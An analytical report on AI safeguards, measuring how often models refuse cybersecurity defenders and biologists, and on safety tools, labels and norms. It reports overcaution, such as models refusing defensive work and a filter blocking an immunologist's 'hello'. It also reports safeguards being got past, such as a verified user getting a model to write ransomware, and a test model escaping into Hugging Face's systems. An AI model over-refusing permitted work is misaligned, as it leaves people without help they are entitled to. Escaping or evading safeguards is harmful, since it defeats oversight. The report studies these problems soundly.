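Developers also block some innocent requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are. Someone who partly defeats the classifier also usually gets answers only to requests within this band. A more accurate classifier would let a developer shrink the margin, but it wouldn't help a defender whose request falls in a category that the developer withholds from everyone, such as writing exploits.

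### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse requests from people known to be cybersecurity defenders. It examined how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. Overall, the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

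The models most often refused requests for the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing the weak points in a computer's settings), 34.3% about analysing malicious software, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares few words with an attacker's work.

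Requests containing one of eleven attack-like words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The paper calls the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests from real students, and those with attack words may also have asked for riskier things. Even if the words themselves led to refusals, they would explain fewer than 40 of the 291, because the percentages imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word.

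Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to how close a request's meaning was to that of harmful requests, which is harder to fix than reliance on a list of forbidden words.

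The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. This is reasonable for a model that can't check anything, but it penalises honest people for explaining themselves. The problem could be worse for AI agents that defend a network by themselves, because their operators normally state the agent's role in its instructions. After a refusal, an agent may also leave the job undone without anybody noticing, whereas a student can try again.

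The rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they included vague or deflecting answers as well as flat denials. In a hand check of 200 answers, the search had marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked 35%, so the paper treats its figures as upper bounds. Scaling 12.2% down in proportion wouldn't give the true rate, though, because the paper describes the 200 answers as a random sample, and the search should have marked only about 12% of a random sample as refusals. All three models are also old, so the study is better evidence of why models refuse defenders' requests than of how often they do so now.

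### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. It had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and told the user. It also limited Fable 5's help with advanced AI development, at first without notice.

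The cybersecurity classifiers covered whole attacks, including scouting a target and moving through its network. In Anthropic's tests with the fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests, and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made some headway in a short test.

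Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It then began diverting most biology and chemistry requests, because it feared that well-funded groups could present dangerous work as ordinary research. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get any answer from Fable 5. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'—or the word 'hello,'" he said in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. He suspected that the biology in his chat history was the reason. Another user posted a picture of the model declining to explain mitochondria, a topic taught to schoolchildren.

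Anthropic's defence was that it could either release the model with a very broad biology filter or hold it back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better filter. This is a good argument for a broad filter, but only until a narrower one exists. Biologists kept the older model they already had, so they were no worse off than under a delay, and everybody else gained. Still, the argument doesn't make the filter fair to the people who bear the whole loss.

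A fallback to a weaker model also burdens users less than a refusal. The user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. A misuser is denied the same difference, so when the gap is small, the safeguard barely affects legitimate users but also does little to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. In finding known software flaws, the scores were 89.6% and 81.3%. These gaps understate what a flagged user loses, because the public gets Opus with safeguards and flagged requests to Fable 5.2 go to versions older than Opus 5.5.

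### An average can hide a blocked profession

If one profession accounts for 4% of sessions, a developer could interrupt every one of that profession's sessions and no others, and truthfully report an interruption rate under 5%. More realistically, suppose that research biologists account for 2% of sessions and that the classifier interrupts 90% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The average rate is then only 3.8%, even though the product hardly works for biologists.

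Averages taken from real use also leave out people who have given up. If half of those biologists cancelled their subscriptions, the average would fall below 3% even if the classifier had not improved. A rate for each kind of work would be much more informative, particularly one measured on a fixed set of legitimate requests written by people in the field.

### What Anthropic changed

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

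According to Anthropic, the Amazon report showed nothing that only Fable 5 could do, since several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but if its tests were right, programmers put up with extra interruptions for almost no gain in safety. The classifier makes more sense as part of what it took to get the model back.

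Later changes loosened some restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could use the new version to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, and that the company calls its safeguards equally robust.

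| 2026 | Change for the public | Still sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| June, Fable 5 | First release | Attack work, much defensive security work, most biology and chemistry |
| July | New security classifier, with more false alarms in coding | The same, and the technique that Amazon reported |
| August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| September, Fable 5.1 | Searching for flaws allowed; about 60% fewer security interventions per coding session | Penetration testing, exploits, scanning programs without their source code, life-science research |
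| November, Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Penetration testing, exploits, most biology research |

If the cuts can be multiplied together, security interventions have fallen by about 84% since the summer and biology interventions by about 91%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways, and part of September's improvement may have only undone July's tightening. Even after September's change, Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's classifiers to trigger more often than Opus 5's, because it had kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

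The biology figure is a misleading average, because almost all of the gain has gone to patients who want a blood test explained and students with homework, and almost none to virologists. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* invited researchers to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but limited those in biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus models.

### Verified access

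For professionals, the main remedy is to check who they are. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so an organisation that passes the checks gets the abilities that Fable's classifiers withhold. Verified access does roughly what Campbell (2026) argues for in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, which is that authorisation should reach a model as a signal from the surrounding system, instead of as words in a prompt that anyone could type.

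Vetting works by lowering *p*, the share of people making a request who mean harm. Refusing a whole group makes sense only when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, where *H* is the harm averted per misuser and *B* is the benefit lost per honest user. Suppose *H* is 20 times *B*, and one in ten strangers who ask for a working exploit means harm. Then refusing averts 2 units of harm for every 0.9 units of benefit lost. If vetting reduces the share to one in a thousand, refusing averts 0.02 units of harm and loses 0.999 units of benefit, so the developer should answer the same request from the vetted group.

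The honest people who remain outside the vetted group still get the refusals, so it matters a great deal who can pass. The conditions of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as Anthropic set them out in October 2026, are hardest on small teams:

- Applicants need a paid plan. Individuals may have to take a live selfie as well as show their ID, and can't go beyond the lowest of the three tiers, which covers defensive work.
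- A testing firm without an accreditation, or some similar public proof of its work, can reach the middle tier only if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A competent consultant who works alone fails.
- Firms in the middle tier must also run background checks and control their staff's devices and outgoing network traffic, which is routine at a bank and a burden for a company of four.
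- Permission covers an organisation's own systems. A firm that does security work for clients needs a separate approval for each service.
- Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. This is awkward for someone handling the records of a client's break-in. Customers who already have an exemption can keep it for their own internal work.

Restrictions also delay legitimate users' work. Anthropic aims to answer middle-tier applicants in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews. Even the two-day target for the lowest tier is too slow for a team that has just discovered an intruder, so defenders have to apply before they need access. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work after approval.

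Foreign teams have had less access than American ones. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited the model to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. By November it described Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted defenders and life scientists. Data retention has also affected people who never applied for restricted access. In June, Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It later exempted some business customers and began building a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers.

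A check can burden honest applicants and still let the wrong people through. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes an early version of the programme. In April he asked Claude for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and the system blocked the request as a cyber violation. He applied for verification and got it within days, on terms that still excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him. He is one user, and the October rules ask for more than he had to provide, but his experience shows that vetting only determines who gets access, and the remaining prohibitions need separate enforcement.

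### Giving defenders the advantage

Verification relies on people applying for access. Differential access is a broader strategy in which a developer shapes who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The developer gives low-risk capabilities to everyone and encourages their use, limits riskier ones to vetted users, and reserves the most dangerous for a few organisations. Those organisations might use them on other people's behalf, for example by staging attacks to test a power company's systems.

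The organisations that find vetting easiest are usually the best defended already. A rural water utility may be more important to protect than a software company, yet have no staff who could safely use an AI tool that writes exploits. It would be a mistake either to give the utility direct access to that tool or to leave it without help.

One solution is to build the capability into a product that does only the defensive part. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code with Mythos 5.2 and suggests repairs, and according to Help Net Security, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also lets approved firms sell defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. The utility's supplier would then handle verification. This hinders honest users much less than a general block, but it helps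 only with tasks that someone has built a product for, and an analyst facing unfamiliar malware needs to ask new questions.

### Judging the request instead of the topic

A developer can also reduce false alarms by judging how much an answer would contribute to an attack, regardless of the user's stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* scores each request on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the task takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

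Four requests about the same code show how the first of these works. Checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. Writing an exploit for each flaw is the main technical work, and finding vulnerable targets and running the exploit against them completes the attack. A ban on the topic treats the last three requests alike. In September, Anthropic began allowing searches for flaws but kept exploits restricted, a boundary that fits this framework.

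The framework also makes decisions more consistent. In a test reported with the framework, three leading models each received two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three refused one and carried out the other. The task was to collect files that seemed to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. Without considering the stated purpose, security experts judged that the task did much of an attacker's work, that it could cause moderate harm and that defenders would rarely need it.

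Judging the content of a request can't separate a penetration tester from a criminal when both need exactly the same exploit, so this method can complement identity checks but not replace them. It also scores one request at a time, while a harmful project can consist of many modest requests. Its authors therefore want monitoring across a user's whole activity, which again has the drawback of retaining user data. Even with the scores, a developer still has to decide how much defensive benefit justifies a given risk.

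### Whether blocked users leave

If honest users switch to open-weight models when they are refused, a restriction hinders them less than it appears to, but it also protects less. The best-documented case is in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Talos, Cisco's security research group. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the cloud model it normally used refused the request, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

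Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it works with open-weight models every day. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't do the same in the middle of a crisis. He also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now put up with restrictions without getting much better results. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests among AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, though he didn't say they were choosing open-weight models.

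One emergency and one founder's impression of his customers show that refusals give users a reason to switch models, though not that users in general are switching. That reason is strongest for the security professionals whom developers most want on their side. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. The advice is sensible for each team, but when work moves to a privately run model, the developer can no longer see it and loses the reports of false alarms it needs to improve its classifiers.

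## What safety tools and norms achieve

A developer's safeguards stop applying when a user switches to another developer's model, while a login code or a feeling of shame works whichever model somebody used. But a tool protects only people who have it switched on, and a norm restrains only people who care what others think of them. Much of the evidence on how well tools and norms work comes from social media, where companies have offered safety tools for longer than AI companies have.

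### Options and defaults

In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a pop-up that suggests closing the app after a set time and that teenagers had to switch on. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, wrote that December that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests kept it on. In August 2026, when US states took Instagram's owner, Meta, to court over harm to children, their lawyers produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teens used the feature, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri admitted that he had promoted Instagram's new safety tools without this information, according to AFP's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

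Both figures can be true because the 90% describes satisfaction only among the few teenagers who wanted a reminder. Of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would have switched the feature on and about 16 would have kept it. PetaPixel's *Instagram CEO Denies Hiding How Few Teens Used Its 'Take a Break'* (2026) reports that Mosseri testified, "Most teens didn't want it."

Meta turned Take a Break on by default for all teen accounts in October 2024. Users rarely change a default. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teens have kept a content setting that the company switched on for them in October 2025. If the same share kept Take a Break on, it would reach 900 in every 1,000 teenagers instead of 18.

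The nine-in-ten figure doesn't measure inertia alone, because a teenager needs a parent's permission to choose the looser content setting. The setting is a restriction for the teenager and a default only for the parent.

A tool can also reach people without helping them. Mosseri told the court that the Take a Break pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Making a tool the default can make it look much less effective even though it helps far more people. Suppose a reminder gets half of the people who ask for one to close the app, but only 5% of everybody else. If 18 of 900 teenagers ask for the reminder, it helps 9 of them. If all 900 get it by default, it helps the same 9 and 44 others. The share of users it helps falls from 50% to 6%, while the number it helps rises almost sixfold.

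A company has more influence when it sets a default than when it offers an option, because it is choosing for nearly everybody. Users can reverse a default, so it is still milder than a restriction. The greater worry is that companies have a commercial reason to leave protective features as options. A reminder to close the app, for example, reduces the time people spend looking at advertisements. Colorado's lawyer pointed out that Meta changed the default only after the states sued it in 2023.

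### Parental controls

Parental controls require more effort from families than a pop-up does. A parent has to learn that they exist, set them up, and usually get the teenager's agreement. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on, according to a Washington Post report cited by Social Media Today. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) reported that the number of supervised teens in the US had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the percentage of teens supervised. If that percentage was still about 10% before the increase, doubling it would leave about 80% of teens unsupervised.

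Some parents don't use parental controls because they have never heard of them. In an Australian survey reported by Mediaweek, most parents didn't use the controls, but 76% of those who had never heard of them said they would consider it. Among parents who did use them, 92% felt better able to protect their family. That figure only measures how parents feel, and parents who set up controls were probably already paying attention.

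Meta's own research is less encouraging. Its Project MYST surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found little association between parental and household factors and how attentive teenagers said they were to their social media use, according to testimony in a Los Angeles trial reported by ProPakistani (2026). This doesn't show that supervision fails, because worried parents may supervise the children who are struggling most, which would hide a real benefit in a survey. A study that offered supervision to randomly chosen families could separate this effect from any benefit of supervision.

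The evidence on what protected accounts keep out is also inconclusive. Instagram puts every teenager in a Teen Account, which is private except to followers the teenager approves. Meta paid Alice, an online safety company, to test the accounts, and Alice found 68% less mature content under the default setting than in a leading competitor's version for teenagers. Under a stricter setting that parents can choose, the reduction was 96%. But in a study by three advocacy groups, which TIME (2025) described and Meta called biased, nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram within six months. The two findings are compatible, since a filter can remove most of the bad material and still leave enough for most teenagers to encounter some of it. Neither study compares similar teenagers with and without the protections.

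Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) adds that Meta launched Teen Accounts partly to reassure lawmakers that it didn't need regulating. This makes independent tests more important, because a company trying to avoid regulation gains from a tool that appears to work, even if it doesn't.

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. The controls start only after a parent sends an invitation and the teenager accepts it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Parents can then set quiet hours, change some settings, and receive alerts when a conversation suggests serious danger. When OpenAI decides that a user has turned 18, it switches the controls off and tells both the parent and the user, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. There seems to be no public figure for how many families have linked accounts.

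In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. They include a filter on sensitive content that the teenager can't turn off. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its testers discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent's, and no parent got an alert. Parents got alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but students could get out of study hours set by a parent if they deleted a tag from the message box.

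OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the testing may have been over before the alerts were working. The testers said that some of their accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of those produced a timely alert either, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Even if OpenAI is right, a delay of hours is a serious flaw, because some parents will link the accounts on the evening they become frightened. The Institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, but it keeps control of its findings, and its "unacceptable" rating hardly suggests that it favored OpenAI.

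The testers also found no evidence that the teen protections reached teenagers who had signed up as adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their activity, but in many days of testing, these accounts never switched to the teen protections, even after the user claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

An alert therefore reaches a parent only if several steps succeed. Suppose OpenAI recognises 70% of teenage users as teenagers, 15% of those have a linked parent, and alerts reach the parent promptly in 80% of emergencies. Parents would then receive prompt alerts in 8.4% of emergencies. Perfect alerts would raise this only to 10.5%, while doubling the number of linked parents would raise it to 16.8%. OpenAI would do more good by getting families to link accounts than by perfecting the alerts, although families have less reason to link accounts if they can't trust the alerts. The teenagers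 outside the system probably include many whose parents are least able to help.

### Warnings and crisis prompts

A warning or a crisis prompt, such as a helpline number, needs no setting up, but the user can ignore it. In its first report on teen use, in October 2026, OpenAI said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or left within five minutes. Some would have done so anyway, especially as reminders appear late in long conversations. If teenagers would have stopped within five minutes in 40% of these conversations without a reminder, its effect is less than ten percentage points. OpenAI could easily measure the effect by withholding the reminder in a random share of conversations.

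Published figures on crisis prompts measure what the chatbot writes, not what the person does next, such as phoning a helpline. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people out of 800 million, showed signs of planning or intending suicide. It also reported that its updated model gave the reply the company wanted in 91% of automated tests on self-harm and suicide, up from 77%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. A year later, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT failed to refer them to professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where they judged a referral necessary.

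Still, there is a good case for showing these prompts before that evidence exists, because a needless one does little harm. If a needless prompt causes 1 unit of annoyance and a useful one gives someone in danger 1,000 units of benefit, showing prompts does more good than harm whenever more than about one reader in 1,000 needs them. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would have to help a much larger share of readers to be justified, since people who want to talk would lose the conversation. This calculation changes if prompts become so common that readers stop noticing them.

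The crisis prompt also has the advantage that its reader is the person at risk. A warning to someone who may hurt others depends on that person's goodwill. Such a warning can inform a student who doesn't know that scanning a stranger's network may be illegal, or a drone pilot who hasn't noticed an airport, but a thief already knows that theft is a crime.

### Labels and provenance marks

Labels on AI-made pictures and videos depend on more than one company. The maker of the generator adds a signal to the file, and the platform where someone posts it reads the signal and shows viewers a label. One kind of signal is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that describes how it was made, usually in a format called C2PA. The other is a watermark hidden in the picture itself. Google said in 2026 that its watermark, SynthID, had marked more than 100 billion items and that OpenAI and others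 were adopting it (*Dream machine*, 2026). People using the generator don't have to do anything, which explains the scale.

Screenshots remove metadata, and some social media sites delete it during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Watermarks survive more editing, but someone can forge one to make a genuine photograph look artificial. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms stripped the marker from an uploaded AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

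Two later audits uploaded AI-made files and counted how many were labeled. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March 2026. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) used 17 files from ten tools and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
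|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The platforms may have improved, but the two tests used different files and tools and the second sample was very small, so the apparent leap on Instagram is weak evidence by itself. Fifteen of the 17 files in the later test carried a detectable signal, yet the four platforms together labelled only 36 of 59 uploads. TikTok, for example, missed both files from OpenAI. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly, while Instagram and YouTube put some in a description that takes a tap or two to open. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals had gone, though Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still worked. A copy reposted elsewhere may therefore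 lack the information a platform needs to label it.

These were also easy cases, because the researchers used ordinary tools and didn't try to hide anything. A fraudster can strip the marks or use an open-weight model that never adds any. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 real posts from searches on politics, war, disasters and AI, and examined 500 by hand. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33% of them. The definition of a deepfake was broad and included realistic synthetic scenes that might mislead a viewer who isn't good at spotting them. The annotators also relied on visible signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

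When platforms label only some AI-made posts, some viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Suppose a quarter of the posts on a topic are AI-made and platforms label a third of those. An unlabelled post then still has an 18% chance of being AI-made, down from 25%. If platforms labelled 90%, the chance would fall to about 3%. At the present level of labelling, a missing label gives viewers almost no information. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite experiments in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that was unlabelled and reduced belief in true claims that were labelled.

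The effect of AI labels on readers depends on the outcome measured. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. Those who saw the label rated the article as less accurate, but the label had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This result is less disappointing than it sounds, because a label identifies a message's origin, and readers who care only about its content have no reason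 to react to that.

Labels may work differently on images. Earlier experiments reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) generally found that labels reduced belief in AI-made images, but one of them tested only misleading images, so it couldn't show whether labels also made people doubt harmless ones. Wording also matters, since readers understood "AI Generated" as a neutral description but took "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to deceive them. In a comparison of ten label designs, every design convinced people that the content was AI-made or edited, but none changed how much they engaged with it.

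A fake video of a person can do damage even when viewers are clearly warned that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral wrong, and the video influenced even those who had first read that it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments with a fake accusation. A specific warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on whether people thought the accused was guilty. Also undermining the witness's credibility didn't make the warning work better.

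These were small experiments with strangers' faces, and judging guilt from a video isn't quite what people do online. But they weaken the idea that platforms can leave defamatory fakes up if they label them, because the person in the video is still harmed even when viewers are told it is fake.

### Opt-out lists for a person's likeness

An opt-out list is meant to protect the person depicted, but it suits celebrities better than private people. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* announced such a list for OpenAI's image generator. It works for a film star, whose name and face the model learned in training and whose agent can fill in the forms. Fakes of a private person are usually made from an uploaded photograph, and a list of names can't stop that because the system can't identify the person in it. To enforce her choice, OpenAI would have to collect an image of her face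 and compare uploads with it, which she might like even less. YouTube similarly asks creators for an identity document and a video selfie to use its tool for finding videos that copy their faces, which it began offering to its paid creators in October 2025.

She would also have to repeat the request at every company, and nobody who runs an open-weight model at home will consult the list. There don't seem to be published figures on how many people have opted out. If the uptake of Take a Break is any guide, the number will be low.

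OpenAI's Sora video app, released in September 2025, used the opposite default for living people, an opt-in. Users had to record their own face and voice before others could put them in a video, and they chose who could do so. If about 2% of people change the default under either system, 98% remain available for use under an opt-out and 2% under an opt-in. But requiring consent also lets politicians block any unflattering satire of themselves, so the better default depends on who is depicted. For private people, consent should be the default because requiring it would prevent little satire.

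### What makes a norm hold

Safety tools don't help when the person who could prevent the harm doesn't want to use them. Social disapproval can prevent some of that harm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a standard account of how in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it (empirical expectations), and they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations).

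The conditions distinguish norms from habits and moral convictions. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a habit, since people do it whatever their neighbours do. Someone who wouldn't make a fake nude of a classmate even if all their friends did is following a moral conviction. Most people's conduct depends more on the group, so changing private opinions may not change behaviour. Everyone in a group chat may dislike a cruel picture but still laugh along because each thinks the others find it funny.

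The two expectations can also conflict. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested this in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), an experiment in which people decided how much money to share with a stranger. Participants learned what most earlier participants had done, what most had thought one should do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, people followed what others had done. Publicising support for a rule is therefore unlikely to make people follow it if they see that almost nobody else does.

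### The 90-day convention for software flaws

Security researchers have a norm of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it, usually with a deadline for the software maker to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that started in 2014 and searches for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. No law imposes the deadline, but it has mostly worked for years. In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw went past its deadline, by the team's own count.

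Bicchieri's conditions fit this convention well. Project Zero publishes its reports with their dates, so everyone can see who followed the rule. Reputation matters in the security profession, and a researcher who publishes early or a company that ignores reports is criticized by people whose opinion counts. The convention also penalizes companies that miss the deadline, because the flaw is then made public.

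The group has changed the rule when it worked badly. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, and Microsoft protested publicly. Within weeks, Google allowed an extra 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a fix. In 2021, it began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to install the fix.

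The convention limits the harm done by honest researchers and careless companies, which is a large part of the problem but not the most dangerous part. It doesn't restrain people who sell flaws to criminals or spy agencies, because those sales are secret.

AI is also straining the 90-day disclosure convention, which assumes that a maintainer gets a manageable number of reports and that few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's open-source scanning strained both assumptions, since it left thousands of reports unresolved and many of its findings were duplicates. Researchers who publish on day 90 regardless expose users of software whose volunteer maintainers could not have fixed the flaw in time. But if researchers keep extending the deadline, companies that could have met it will learn that they can miss it. A deadline that depended on the maintainer's capacity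 would be fairer, but it would make breaches somewhat harder to spot.

### Disclosure of AI use in publishing

Scientific journals have tried to establish a different kind of norm, that authors should declare when AI helped write a paper. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (2025), found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. But among about 75,000 papers published since 2023, they found only 76 that disclosed any use of AI.

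Researchers use language models much more than they disclose. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied 15 million biomedical abstracts and looked for words that suddenly became common after chatbots arrived. They estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 were written with help from language models. Some researchers have a legitimate reason not to disclose their use, because certain publishers exempt light editing, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

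Both of Bicchieri's expectations are missing here, because authors rarely see anyone else disclose and readers can't tell who should have. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, although those exposed by somebody else lost even more trust. An author who expects nobody to find out therefore does better by saying nothing. Creators on social media have a similar reason not to disclose, since Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts got less engagement.

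Journals could change expectations about disclosing AI use by asking every author a routine question with several acceptable answers, such as "language editing" or "none", so that disclosure no longer looks like an admission of wrongdoing. Universities could do the same, and students are more likely to be candid if the form lists checking grammar with a chatbot as an ordinary use. Failure to disclose does limited harm. An undeclared edit to an abstract misleads readers about how the authors worked, but usually not about the results, and a journal can retract a paper whose results turn out to be invented.

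### Sexual deepfakes among young people

Most young people already disapprove of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). In the survey, 84% recognised that these pictures harm the person depicted, about 6% said someone had made such a picture of them, and 2% admitted to making one. People probably under-report making them, and victims may not know that a picture exists.

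Those numbers show that a strong norm can still fail to protect people. In a school of 1,000 pupils where 98% would never make a fake nude, if the other 20 each make pictures of three classmates, with no overlap, there are 60 victims, or 6% of the school. For a social norm, 98% compliance is very high. Far more than 2% of people break speed limits or copy homework, and roads and schools still function. But one boy with an app can make many pictures in an afternoon, and a single picture may drive a girl out of her school.

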